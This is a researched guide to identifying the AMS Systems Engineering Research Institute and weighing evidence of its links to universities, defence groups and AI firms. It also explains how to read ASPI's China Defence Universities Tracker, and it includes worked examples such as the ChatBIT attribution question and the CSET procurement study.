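# The Systems Engineering Research Institute of China's Academy of Military Sciences: its university and industry ties and how to screen them

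## What the institute is and how to recognise it in a document

The Systems Engineering Research Institute (系统工程研究院) is a research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. It belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's highest-level research organisation. Its known fields are communications, logistics, information system security, and the study of how weapons work together as one force. Civilian universities worldwide teach systems engineering, which is the design and testing of a complex whole as well as its parts, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of a military tie.

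There is little public evidence about the institute itself. Outsiders have written mostly about the whole academy or the PLA at large, and what is true of either may not be true of the institute.

### The academy and its 2017 reform

The PLA founded AMS in 1958 to develop military theory on Marxist lines. Its main job became doctrine, the internal guidelines for how forces fight at every level from the small unit to the whole war. It also drafts China's defence white papers and reports directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University wrote in *China's "New" Academy of Military Science* (China Brief, January 2019) that the academy's weakness was that its doctrine writers had hardly any contact with the military's own scientists, let alone civilian ones.

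The 2017 reform was meant to close that gap. AMS took in six research institutes, including the Systems Engineering Research Institute, from the PLA's former general departments, the headquarters bodies that had run staff work, politics, logistics and armaments. The other five covered military medicine, defence technology innovation, chemical defence, defence engineering and military law. AMS regrouped its own theorists into a War Institute and a Military Political Work Institute, bringing the total to eight. It also kept a graduate department and two centres. The Commission appointed Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, an engineer who had run the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), as president of AMS.

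As of early 2019, Wuthnow had found few examples of cooperation between AMS institutes, and people at AMS suggested to him that its scholars still worked mostly in their old communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing. This still matters for screening, because a unit that kept its old premises and colleagues may well have kept its old name on papers too.

In its own introduction, carried in Peking University's *军事科学院简介* (2021), AMS says it has 25 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering, six state key laboratories and more than 200 military and provincial ones. The introduction doesn't break these figures down by institute, so they don't show how many belong to the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

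Organisation charts from the reform years should also be dated, because the PLA has since reorganised. In 2024 it made what CNA (2024), a US research organisation, called its most significant national-level changes in nearly a decade. These included a new Information Support Force for network information systems, an area close to the institute's communications work. It is not publicly known whether any of the institute's units moved as a result.

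### What the institute does

In February 2019 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, reported that the institute had assigned its researchers to find out what frontline troops most urgently needed. Military Periscope's *Researchers Seek To Bolster Military's Comms, Logistics Capabilities* (2019) relayed the story to English readers via the South China Morning Post. The story is one of the few public accounts that name the institute, and it comes from the PLA's own press. It shows what the leadership wanted from the researchers but not what they delivered.

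The institute's laboratories are stronger evidence of what it does. A database of Chinese defence research bodies kept by CASI, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, lists the institute only as the parent of two defence key laboratories, which work on military technology. One is for information system security. The other is for "weapons and equipment systems research", and its English name is the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation. They suggest that the institute models how weapons and networks perform together as a force and protects the networks that connect them.

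Little is known about which older bodies went into the institute. China Brief traces it to the former general departments but gives no further detail. CASI gives one alias, the Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering (北京系统工程研究所). That name ends in 所, which usually marks a smaller unit than the 院 in the institute's own name, so the alias may be a predecessor or a component. CASI gives no date or note that would settle this. A medical equipment institute in Tianjin may also have gone into the institute, though CASI lists it under the academy's medical arm.

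### Military-civil fusion

The reform of AMS also served a wider policy, military-civil fusion (军民融合), under which China uses civilian science and industry to strengthen its military and vice versa. Fritz (2021), in *The foundation for innovation under military-civil fusion*, traces the idea to Mao Zedong, who wanted equipment with both military and civilian uses. Deng Xiaoping spoke of civil-military integration from 1982, Jiang Zemin had his own version, and Hu Jintao put the present term in a party congress report in 2007. Fusion became a national strategy in 2015, under Xi Jinping. It differs from Deng's integration mainly in scope, as planners are to build defence needs into economic development as a whole, with coordination at national level.

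Universities' role in the policy is to supply basic research and trained people. In March 2020 the president of Beijing Institute of Technology, one of seven universities with deep roots in the defence industry, said that universities should seek out cooperation with the military and with companies. Fritz sees a complication for foreign partners, because the Chinese universities that served the policy at home were still catching up in science and engineering and so kept looking for collaborators abroad.

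Firms encounter the military-civil fusion policy largely as a business opportunity. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania's (2023) testimony to a US congressional commission, describes how this works. The PLA opened a procurement website in 2015 to show new suppliers what it wanted. In 2017 the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm set up a rapid-response unit, first in Shenzhen, to adapt commercial technology on short deadlines. Local governments launched investment funds, and the army and navy ran contests for unmanned vehicles.

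Practice lags behind this, and Kania judged the results uneven, with more progress in emerging industries than in traditional defence sectors. One fund reportedly raised about 30.2 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) in its first round in 2016, but she warned that the amounts announced may not match the amounts invested. She expected only a limited share of technology companies to work actively with the PLA in the near term. She thought the state could force a company to hand over technology, but policy had relied mainly on incentives.

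There are signs that joint work has grown since then. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which runs a database of Chinese institutions with military links, revised its risk ratings in 2025 to reflect the growth of defence research at Chinese universities. It also found a rapid rise in dual-use research centres connected to large technology companies. Kania's doubts about results could still be right even if there is more joint work, and outsiders cannot measure those results well.

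The policy is of little use for screening a particular case. It covers the whole country, and a university's general duty to support the military does not show which military body, if any, it works with. Similarly, AMS as a whole has a cooperation agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which Kania dates to 2018, but this does not establish that the Systems Engineering Research Institute takes part.

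### Names that identify the institute

The Chinese affiliation line is the best evidence. A full one names the parent (军事科学院) and the unit (系统工程研究院). CASI writes the parent's name in two ways, so a search for one exact string can miss a match. Searching for 系统工程研究院 together with the four characters 军事科学 finds both.

| Form | Where it occurs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 军事科学院系统工程研究院 | CASI, under the information security laboratory | The institute |
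| 军事科学研究院系统工程研究院 | CASI, under the weapons systems laboratory | The institute |
| Institute of Systems Engineering | CASI | The institute, if AMS stands beside it |
| System Engineering Institute | China Brief | The institute, if AMS stands beside it |
| Systems Engineering Institute | Military Periscope | The institute, if AMS stands beside it |
| Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering (北京系统工程研究所) | CASI, as an alias | A strong lead; check the date and the parent |

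The institute's English name varies because 研究院 has no fixed translation. CASI's database lists the air force's 研究院 as a "Research Institute" in one row and a "Research Academy" in another, so "Academy of Systems Engineering" is also worth searching for. The parent's name varies too, between "Academy of Military Science" and "Academy of Military Sciences".

An author can also name only the laboratory, without the institute or the academy. CASI notes that defence key laboratories commonly drop the word "defence" from their names. A paper from the institute could therefore list only "National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Information System Security" (信息系统安全技术重点实验室), which looks civilian. The simulation laboratory's short Chinese name, 复杂系统仿真总体重点实验室, looks civilian too. Both names belong on any list of search terms.

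Some entries are too ambiguous to identify on their own. On its research portal, Beijing Institute of Technology lists a "Systems Engineering Research Institute" among its outside partners, with no parent body and the type "Unknown". This matches the institute's name exactly, but China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned group, also has a Systems Engineering Research Institute, whose Chinese name ends in the same seven characters. The entry could refer to either, and the only way to tell is to check the underlying papers, in Chinese where possible.

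### Bodies with similar names

The Systems Engineering Research Institute is most likely to be confused with another part of AMS, the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (国防科技创新研究院), which came out of the same reform and has the academy's best-known AI work. Kania places three centres there, for artificial intelligence, unmanned systems and cross-disciplinary frontier technology. An older ASPI entry for AMS lists the two institutes as separate subsidiaries (the Luxembourg computer-security centre CIRCL hosts a copy). A paper on drone swarms or machine learning with an AMS affiliation is therefore, if anything, more likely to come from the innovation institute than from the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

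NUDT is a military university outside AMS that does a great deal of systems engineering. Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2022), for example, describe software for planning defence technology developed by NUDT's complex-systems team. Their paper appeared in 系统工程与电子技术 (*Systems Engineering and Electronics*), so a keyword search would flag both its subject and the journal's name. NUDT also has a Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering, which CASI also links to the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state defence electronics group. The laboratory's name differs by one word from that of the institute's laboratory for information system *security*.

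The institute can be confused with the air force's own Institute of Systems Engineering (空军研究院系统工程所), which is under the air force's research academy. The air force, army and navy also each have a weapons systems laboratory, and the names of these laboratories differ from that of the institute's laboratory by little more than the name of the service. The space industry's China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering also has a similar name, and it has sponsored a joint research centre with the institute, so both names can appear in one document.

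Some of these errors are more serious than others. A reader who mistakes the air force's institute for the AMS one has the wrong unit but has still correctly identified a military tie. Mistaking the shipbuilder for the AMS institute means treating a state-owned company as part of the armed forces, which may have different legal consequences.

### ChatBIT and the label "AMS researchers"

ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model, shows how easily a finding about the academy can be misattributed to one of its parts. Cheung (2024) reported in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that AMS researchers had built ChatBIT on Llama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and whose weights developers can download and modify. They adapted it for military dialogue and open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available material.

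In the developers' tests, ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT answered accurately and Vicuna answered incorrectly. The developers concluded that ChatBIT was ready for military question-answering and operational support, but word-overlap scores and a comparison with only one model of the same size are weak evidence for that.

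ChatBIT's attribution needs as much care as its performance. Cheung names the paper's six authors (Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin, Wei Shunping, Geng Guotong, Li Weiwei and Li Yugang) but gives no unit for any of them, and the phrase "researchers from AMS" leaves unclear whether all six work there. A screener who knows that the Systems Engineering Research Institute handles military communications and information security might file ChatBIT under it, but Cheung's account doesn't support that. Based on subject alone, the innovation institute's AI centre or the academy's Military Science Information Center would be a more natural guess, though also an unsupported one.

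The paper came out in March 2024 in 国防科技 (*National Defense Technology*), but the journal's name doesn't identify the unit either, because the Chinese names of both NUDT and the innovation institute begin with the same four characters. Checking each author's affiliation in the Chinese original for 系统工程研究院 would settle the question. Without that check, the accurate entry in a screening file is "AMS, unit unknown".

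## How to find and weigh its links to universities, defence groups and AI firms

The Systems Engineering Research Institute's clearest outside tie on record is its joint research centre with the China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering. There is no confirmed example of a paper that institute staff wrote with a civilian university, though such papers may well exist. Any ties to CETC or commercial AI firms are also unconfirmed. These gaps in the evidence do not show that the institute works alone.

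Anyone screening a possible partner will therefore have to search case by case, using methods that have worked on better-documented parts of the PLA, on CETC and on universities. Papers are the easiest place to start, followed by funding acknowledgements, patents, joint laboratories and training programmes, and finally procurement notices. The later sources are usually harder to find and provide stronger evidence of a link.

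### Affiliation lines in papers

The search starts with the Chinese names of the institute and its two laboratories. For each paper found, the screener matches every author to a unit, usually by the small numbers printed after the names, and notes the date. An affiliation line proves which employer an author gave when the paper appeared, but not that this employer had any agreement with the co-authors' employers.

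A single paper shared by two institutions often has a personal explanation. For example, someone may finish a degree at a civilian university, take a military post and then publish the student work under both affiliations. The biographies in *Integrated Sensing and Covert Communication In Low-Altitude Networks* (2026) appear to include a similar career. One author received a degree from Xidian University in Xi'an in 2018 and now lectures at the PLA's Army Engineering University. If he had published his student work after changing jobs, the paper would have listed both universities even if they had never cooperated.

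AMS's recruitment is likely to produce such cases. The Academy of Military Sciences' *军事科学院2025年选拔招录硕士和博士研究生的通知* (2024), a recruitment notice, invited final-year science and engineering students from leading universities to enlist and continue their studies at the academy. Those who didn't meet the enlistment standard could still enter as civilian postgraduates, so an AMS affiliation doesn't prove that an author is a serving soldier. The recruiting team works on testing AI systems, tracing the origin of code and detecting software vulnerabilities. This is close to the institute's work on information security but, as with ChatBIT, a matching subject doesn't identify the unit.

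Co-authorship is persuasive evidence of a link when it is repeated. If different people at the same two organisations keep publishing together for several years, one person changing jobs no longer explains it.

### A paper worked through

A paper from the military university NUDT can substitute for an institute paper. *Integrating Communication, Sensing and Computing in Satellite Internet of Things* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2023) discusses satellite networks that connect scattered devices and also sense and compute. Yong Zuo is a professor at NUDT. Mingyang Yue and Huiyuan Yang were doctoral students at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), where Xiaojun Yuan is a professor. Liantao Wu is an associate professor at East China Normal University.

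The article reviews challenges and opportunities, so it offers a military reader design ideas more than a working system. The subject is dual-use, because forces far from any ground station could use this kind of network, and so could shipping companies or weather services. That doesn't show that the PLA asked for the work. The next step is to check the funders, because a grant held jointly by NUDT and UESTC would point to planned cooperation.

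Two details in the biographies could mislead a screener. Zuo is also an adjunct professor at Xiangjiang Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab, and if he listed only one of them on a paper, a search for NUDT would miss it. Wu's email address has a misspelled ShanghaiTech University domain, although his biography places him at East China Normal University. He may have changed jobs, but a count based on email domains would credit the wrong university.

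The paper is evidence of a tie between an NUDT professor and a research group at UESTC. The evidence is weaker for East China Normal, which has one author on the paper. Neither case amounts to a partnership between institutions, and the same caution applies to a single paper from the institute with the same pattern of authors.

### Funding acknowledgements and patents

A paper's acknowledgements can reveal military interest that its affiliations don't. *Multi-Target Coordinated Search Algorithm for Swarm Robotics Considering Practical Constraints*, a paper on robot swarms, credits China's National Defense Basic Research Program alongside education and university funds from Hunan province. Defence money paid for part of the work, but a screener can't tell from the programme's name which military body, if any, wanted the result.

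The grant number (JCKY2019403D006) is the most useful part of that acknowledgement. Searching for it could turn up other papers from the same project, perhaps with authors who list a military employer. It is also more reliable than searching by the university's name, since the acknowledgement misprints Hunan University of Science and Technology as "Human University".

The applicant field on a patent is the one to check, because it names the organisation that claims the rights. If the institute and a university apply together, they have agreed to share an invention, which is better evidence of a tie than a joint paper. If only one of them applies, an inventor linked to both may again be someone who changed jobs.

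Patent applications show where the PLA and its suppliers are heading, but they are weak evidence that anyone has built a working system. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, used them to show that the PLA has designed ways to apply generative AI to intelligence work, such as processing satellite images. In an application from December 2024, a state-owned defence research institute proposed training a military language model on material that included intercepted signals and reports from human sources.

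### Joint laboratories and training

Joint centres are stronger evidence because both organisations have to agree to them. On 24 July 2026 Harbin Engineering University, another of the seven defence-industry universities, signed a framework agreement with CETC's 22nd Research Institute, which studies how radio waves travel. They jointly founded the Research Centre for Electromagnetic Space Cognition and Utilisation. Harbin Engineering University (2026) reported that the heads of both organisations appointed Lin Yun and Guo Lantu as directors. The centre will focus on electronic information and electromagnetic technologies for difficult environments such as oceans and polar regions.

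This tie is well documented, with a date, a signed agreement, a subject and named directors whose later papers anyone can look up. Both sides also described years of earlier cooperation. The announcement gives no budget or list of projects, so it is not yet clear how much work the centre will do. It is firm evidence about Harbin and the 22nd institute, but not about the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

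Training programmes can be just as strong evidence of a link. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2024年上海交通大学-中国电子科技集团联培基地专业学位硕士研究生招生简章* (2024), an admissions brochure, lists 40 master's places at a training base inside CETC institutes, in fields including wireless communication, sensing, operating systems and AI. These are planned places, so confirming actual enrolment requires another source. For doctoral students, the equivalent evidence is a joint programme or a thesis with a supervisor from each organisation.

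### Procurement notices and the CSET study

A contract award is direct evidence that an organisation has agreed to supply the military. The largest public study of such awards in AI is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

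They first searched the notices for Chinese keywords, then had a language model judge whether each purchase fitted their definition of AI. A person decided the cases where the keywords and the model disagreed. Their broad definition covered data collection and hardware that could support AI, and the title keywords included "data" and "server", so many of the contracts may be for fairly ordinary equipment.

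A total of 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parents. Of the top 15 winners, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. CETC led the state-owned groups, with 90 contracts from 155 bids, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92.

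Of the 338 organisations, 243 were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. The 243 firms won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned enterprises, so the established groups still received most of the money.

Some of these firms supply more than software. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, won six of the contracts and has also sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues describe that sale as one of the first known cases of a firm not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete system.

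Private firms won 61% of the contracts they bid for and state-owned enterprises 63%. These similar rates are only limited evidence of fairly open competition, because each notice lists at most three bidders, so many losing bids are missing, and the ownership categories rely on what firms report about themselves. The private firm with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital (20), was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were behind the group that took it over.

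The totals cover PLA buyers in general and a few state-owned defence firms, so CETC's 90 contracts don't show whether the institute was ever a customer. The institute is more likely to appear in such records as a buyer than as a supplier, so screeners should look for it in the purchaser field of the original notices, where the PLA has left it readable.

The PLA publishes requests for proposals before it picks a supplier, so a request from the institute would reveal its priorities but no partner. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, covers thousands of these requests from the same two years, including ones for decision-support systems, better sensors and software that merges data from several sources.

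### Commercial AI firms

The usual difficulty with AI firms is telling a partner from a company whose product anyone can use. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Baidu, one of the companies it named, lost about HK$36 billion in value when its Hong Kong shares fell 11.5% the next Monday.

The SCMP report on Baidu rested on a December 2023 paper by researchers at a PLA information engineering university. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that an experiment on Baidu's Ernie and another commercial model, Spark, did not show a link between the companies and the PLA. Judged on that paper alone, the argument is sound, because researchers can prompt a public model without its maker's cooperation.

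The companies may still have military business. Spark comes from iFlytek, whose former subsidiary won the 20 contracts in the CSET study. Those contracts are good evidence of a military link, unlike the experiment.

Claims about which AI models the PLA as a whole uses need the same care. Recorded Future judged that the PLA very likely uses models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud, as well as foreign models from Meta and OpenAI. Using a company's model doesn't by itself make that company a military partner, whether it is DeepSeek or OpenAI.

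Marketing is another weak source. In a review of patents, tenders and papers, BusinessWorld described a white paper from Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems to military vehicles. The company claimed that its technology, built on Huawei chips, can quickly identify targets in satellite images. The white paper is good evidence that Landship wants military customers, but its performance claims need independent support, and it doesn't show that Huawei took part in the work.

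### Ranking the evidence

The table assumes that the record identifies the institute itself, except where it states otherwise.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it supports | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded contract or signed joint centre | A tie between institutions | Both units' Chinese names, date, subject |
| Joint training programme | A tie between institutions for that intake | Year, places, host department |
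| Patent with joint applicants | Shared rights in one invention | Application number, applicants, inventors |
| Repeated papers by different authors | A working relationship between groups | Years, number of papers, senior authors |
| One co-authored paper | Contact between individuals | Each author's employer and career |
| Defence grant, no institute author | Military or defence-industry interest | Grant number, "military body unknown" |
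| Use of a firm's public model | No tie by itself | Product, version, how the authors got access |

Evidence is stronger when different kinds of records support the same conclusion. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* gives an example from January 2024, when Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers published a study of AI-run "kill webs", networks that would direct weapons and adjust to changes in a battle at sea. Six days later, the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea. The paper alone would have shown an interest in military problems, but not that the PLA was paying for the work.

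How recently a link was active also matters. A 2018 framework agreement with no later papers, students or contracts may have lapsed, while a modest tie that produces a paper every year is probably still active.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to credit the institute with a tie that belongs to its parent or to another AMS institute. For example, Shanghai Jiao Tong University has offered a joint master's programme with the academy's defence engineering institute. Its brochures for 2024 and 2025 admissions, *2024年上海交通大学-军事科学院国防工程研究院联合培养专业学位硕士研究生招生简章* (2024) and *2025年上海交通大学-军事科学院国防工程研究院联合培养专业学位硕士研究生招生简章* (2024), each offered eight places.

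This is a firm, repeated tie with AMS, and a file on Shanghai Jiao Tong should include it. But the programme is in civil engineering, and the partner is the 国防工程研究院, not the Systems Engineering Research Institute. The two institutes' Chinese names end in the same five characters (工程研究院), so a hurried reader, or someone searching for those characters alone, could easily confuse them.

Double counting is also common. Fan (2018), in *Northwestern Polytechnical University and CSSC 716 Research Institute Sign Strategic Cooperation Agreement*, gives the partner's parent as CSSC in the headline and as China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation in the text. The university's website also carries the article twice, under "University-Enterprise Cooperation" and "Domestic Cooperation". The agreement was signed in November, but the web page is dated the following January. A careless researcher could count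 this one agreement as two partnerships with different companies in different years. Matching the Chinese names, the signatories and the signing date prevents this.

The problem is greater with large groups. CETC, for example, has 47 national-level research institutes and more than 700 constituent bodies, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In the CSET study, 439 organisations had won at least two contracts. McFaul and colleagues then counted subsidiaries under their parent organisations, which reduced the number to 338. Combining them makes sense for measuring how much business a group does, but a screening file should keep the subsidiary's name, because a contract with CETC's 54th institute is not evidence of a link to its 22nd.

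A tie may exist even if no public record shows it, and the work that matters most to the PLA is probably the least likely to appear in public. The CSET dataset excludes classified documents and lacks a batch of notices from early 2023. About a quarter of the notices give no contract value, rising to 36% for contracts won by research institutions. Many project titles also replace the system's name with the character 某 ("a certain"), as in "a certain decision-support system".

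When a search finds no tie, the screener should therefore record which databases they searched, which Chinese names they used, and the date. With those details on file, they can accurately write "no public tie found", but not "no tie", because no open search can establish that.

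## What the ASPI tracker says about the institute and how to read it

The China Defence Universities Tracker is more useful for checking the institute's possible partners than the institute itself. The Systems Engineering Research Institute appears only as one line in the list of subsidiaries under its parent, AMS. That line comes from a copy that predates ASPI's 2025 expansion of the database, and the current AMS entry is open only to subscribers.

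### What the tracker contains

ASPI launched the database in November 2019 with funding from the US State Department, as ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) acknowledges. Alex Joske wrote the launch report and built the database with a team that included Audrey Fritz and Elsa Kania. Fritz and Kania have also written separately on military-civil fusion, so their papers do not independently confirm the tracker when they agree with it.

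A full entry gives an institution's Chinese name, aliases, supervising agencies, any sanctions listings, and any known espionage or misconduct. It also records security credentials, designated research areas and defence laboratories. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019) explains these last three.

Security credentials allow a university or company to take part in classified weapons projects. They come in three classes, roughly equivalent to top secret, secret and confidential. More than 150 universities held them by November 2017. Military units seem to be outside this system, although they use it to vet the organisations they work with. AMS could therefore do classified work even if the tracker lists no security credentials for it.

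Designated defence research areas are disciplines that SASTIND, China's defence industry agency, has approved at universities it supervises. Universities treat them as a step towards getting a defence laboratory.

The most prestigious defence laboratories are the national defence science and technology key laboratories, which the PLA and SASTIND jointly supervise. China had 74 by 2009, and Joske found 39 of them in civilian universities. The others belong to defence conglomerates and PLA units. He also found 36 "key discipline" laboratories, which have lower status, and 53 defence laboratories under the Ministry of Education. The laboratories' English names often hide their military purpose. A key discipline laboratory may be called a "fundamental science" laboratory, and the label "B-category" may be the only sign of a Ministry of Education laboratory's defence role.

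### How ASPI assigns risk levels

ASPI rates institutions as low, medium, high or very high risk based on how close they are to China's military and security agencies. Its analysts fill in a matrix for each institution that covers the number of defence laboratories and research topics, partnerships with the defence industry, the supervising agency and any known misconduct. They can also add other factors. For example, Shanghai University is rated high partly because of its links to China's territorial claims in the South and East China seas.

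The first sentence of each profile's overview gives the reasons for the rating, so readers can check them. ASPI's public account of its method doesn't include the weights, so outsiders can't recalculate the rating. ASPI doesn't rate the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, and a missing rating there should not be mistaken for a low one.

In 2019 the "very high" group had 92 members: 52 PLA institutions, 12 defence conglomerates, eight security or intelligence bodies and 20 civilian universities. Every institution rated lower was a civilian university, so the levels helped readers compare civilian universities but did not distinguish one PLA body from another.

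### The AMS entry

The older copy of ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, hosted by CIRCL, lists eight subsidiaries of AMS, including the "Institute of Systems Engineering (系统工程研究院)". It gives no risk level for AMS and no further information about the institute.

The same entry lists 14 items under "major defence laboratories". Four are whole AMS institutes, for military medicine, chemical defence, defence technology innovation and defence engineering. The list omits the Systems Engineering Research Institute and the two laboratories that CASI places under it. The description of AMS focuses on the innovation institute and its work on unmanned systems, AI, biotechnology and quantum technology.

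This is probably a gap in the compilation. ASPI warns that entries may not show all of an institution's defence links, and CASI's listing is evidence that the laboratories exist. The omission doesn't make the institute less military than the other four.

ASPI tagged AMS with seven research topics, including AI, chemistry and quantum, but not "information and communication engineering", a tag it gave to several other PLA bodies. Anyone who filtered the older data by that topic would miss AMS, although communications is one of the institute's known fields. Searching for AMS by its Chinese name is safer.

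Because AMS is a PLA institution, its 2019 rating would have been "very high". Its current rating is not public. A lower rating would be surprising, since the method measures closeness to the military, but a screener should confirm the rating before quoting it. ASPI's release notes up to November 2026 list changes to other PLA bodies, including NUDT and the Army Engineering University, but none specific to AMS. An April 2026 refresh of sanctions data covered every institution then in the database.

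Free sources can fill in some of the record on the institute's parent, AMS. OpenSanctions' page *Academy of Military Science*, for example, shows that AMS is on Canada's list of named research organisations.

### The 2025 expansion

ASPI expanded the tracker to more than 180 institutions in September 2025. It added about 20 and made major updates to more than 60 existing profiles, so the new research did not cover most entries. In September 2026, it added 16 more institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau.

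The new material on the defence industry and company-sponsored research centres is the most relevant to the institute's possible partners. According to *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, an announcement on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist, ASPI revised its risk ratings partly because dozens of leading universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned defence manufacturers. The expansion also covered research partnerships with Russia, and a deal with the corporate intelligence firm WireScreen added data on company ties and technology purchases for more than 50 institutions.

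Firms are harder to look up than universities. The database covers 12 state defence conglomerates, including CETC, but ASPI says nobody has publicly catalogued their hundreds or even thousands of subsidiaries. ASPI left private suppliers out of the project. A commercial AI firm may therefore appear in a university's profile without an entry of its own.

A rating should be cited with its date because it can change. A university that was rated "medium" in 2019 and "high" after the expansion may have taken on more defence work, or ASPI may have found evidence of older work. Comparing the reasons at the top of the profile with those in an archived copy may show which.

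ASPI now charges for access to the tracker. According to its *Help & Support* page, the charge keeps the project sustainable and protects research that others often republish. Buyers can choose single seats, bulk packages or an unlimited licence for a whole organisation, and groups of organisations can buy together. The profiles of Harbin Institute of Technology, Peking University and Shanghai University remain free. ASPI hides most rows on the tracker's front page from readers without an account.

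The paywall gives universities a reason to use the older free copy, especially small ones with no research-security budget. That copy is still useful for Chinese names, aliases and subsidiaries, but it is a poor source for current ratings or partnerships.

### Looking up a partner: Peking University

A screener should check the parent body first, then the civilian partner, then the laboratory or department named on the paper. For each claim that matters, the screener should open the source and note its date. There is no confirmed paper written jointly by the institute and a civilian university to use as an example. Peking University (PKU) is a reasonable substitute because it has a documented tie to AMS and a free profile.

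The parent, AMS, needs no further checking here. ASPI rates the civilian partner "high" in its *Peking University* profile, citing the number of defence laboratories and research areas, defence-industry ties, supervision by SASTIND, a secret-level clearance and links to China's nuclear weapons programme. AMS is not among the reasons, so the rating isn't evidence of a link to AMS or the institute.

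Much further down, the profile mentions a joint doctoral programme in information science and mechanics that PKU and AMS set up in 2021, designed around the academy's needs. The profile doesn't name the AMS unit, and as with ChatBIT, the subject alone isn't enough to identify it, so the file should list it as "AMS, unit unknown".

The risk at PKU depends heavily on the department. PKU's Advanced Technology Institute oversees the university's defence research and four major defence laboratories. One has "Fundamental Science" in its English name, and another has the Ministry of Education's B-category label in its Chinese name. If a co-author works in either, the risk is more specific than the university's rating suggests. ASPI lists two more laboratories, for machine perception and for processes on the earth's surface, as doing dual-use research but possibly not dedicated to defence. PKU's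 three designated defence research areas are all nuclear, and so not closely related to the Systems Engineering Research Institute's known fields.

The source for the doctoral programme is a June 2025 archived copy of a page on PKU's website. A screener should search the Chinese text for 系统工程研究院 and the names of supervisors, then look for recent students or theses to see whether the programme is still running.

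Other footnotes also need checking. The profile's claim about PKU's joint programmes with Moscow State University links to a page on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website. The page may well support the claim, but readers should check it before repeating the claim.

| Tie in PKU's profile | Date | What to record about the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Joint doctoral programme with AMS | 2021 | Tie to the parent, unit unknown |
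| Cooperation with CETC and many of its institutes | Since 2019 | No tie shown; identify the CETC institutes |
| Joint physics centre with the body that runs China's nuclear weapons programme | 2017 | No tie shown; serious in its own right |
| Framework agreement with the PLA Navy | 2013 | No tie shown; look for later work |

A second free ASPI profile, *Harbin Institute of Technology*, records a similar tie to AMS, whose president, Yang Xuejun, visited the university in February 2025 to expand joint research and doctoral training. These ties make doctoral programmes a sensible place to look for the institute's civilian partners, but neither profile names the AMS unit involved, so neither confirms a partner.

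### Objections to the tracker

Named critics of the tracker's method and direct Chinese replies to it are hard to find in public sources. The objections still deserve an answer, and ASPI addresses most of them in its published guidance.

A single risk level for a whole university hides large differences between its departments. More than 4% of PKU's undergraduates who found jobs in 2023 went into the defence and military sector. At the seven universities with the strongest historical ties to defence, just under 30% of employed graduates did so in 2017 and 2018.

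Press coverage can obscure these differences further. The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities* reported that the Australian National University had links with at least five of those seven, and that one of them, Harbin Institute of Technology, took part in ANU's summer schools. The rating is relevant, but the risk depends on what the summer schools taught and who attended. ASPI similarly says that a small liberal arts college planning a summer language course has less to worry about than a large research university. It says the ratings are not an automatic blacklist and that users should adapt them to their needs. That is reasonable, but it leaves users to assess individual departments themselves.

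A link also doesn't prove that research reached the military. ASPI's method doesn't require such proof, because the ratings estimate the risk that a foreign partner's work could end up supporting China's military. A high rating is a reason to look at the project, but it isn't a finding that a particular paper or technology went to the PLA.

Entries also go out of date, and those for minor PLA bodies may be the most outdated. ASPI's *Navy Logistics Academy* (2019) page still had an October 2019 date after the expansion. ASPI now publishes regular updates, but each covers only some institutions.

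Even a current profile can mislead someone who compares it with an old one. ASPI now counts 10 designated defence research areas at Harbin Institute of Technology, compared with an earlier figure of 47 defence disciplines. The number fell because the authorities retired the old classification and capped each designated university at 10 areas, and Harbin regrouped its existing fields under broader headings rather than dropping 37 of them.

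One objection to the tracker is that it was launched with US government money, so ASPI might select evidence that suits its funder. ASPI says it produces the tracker independently and under its own editorial rules. Readers can test that to some extent, because many of the claims rest on Chinese universities' own announcements. But funding could still influence which institutions and ties the researchers look for, and readers can't tell from the footnotes what was left out.

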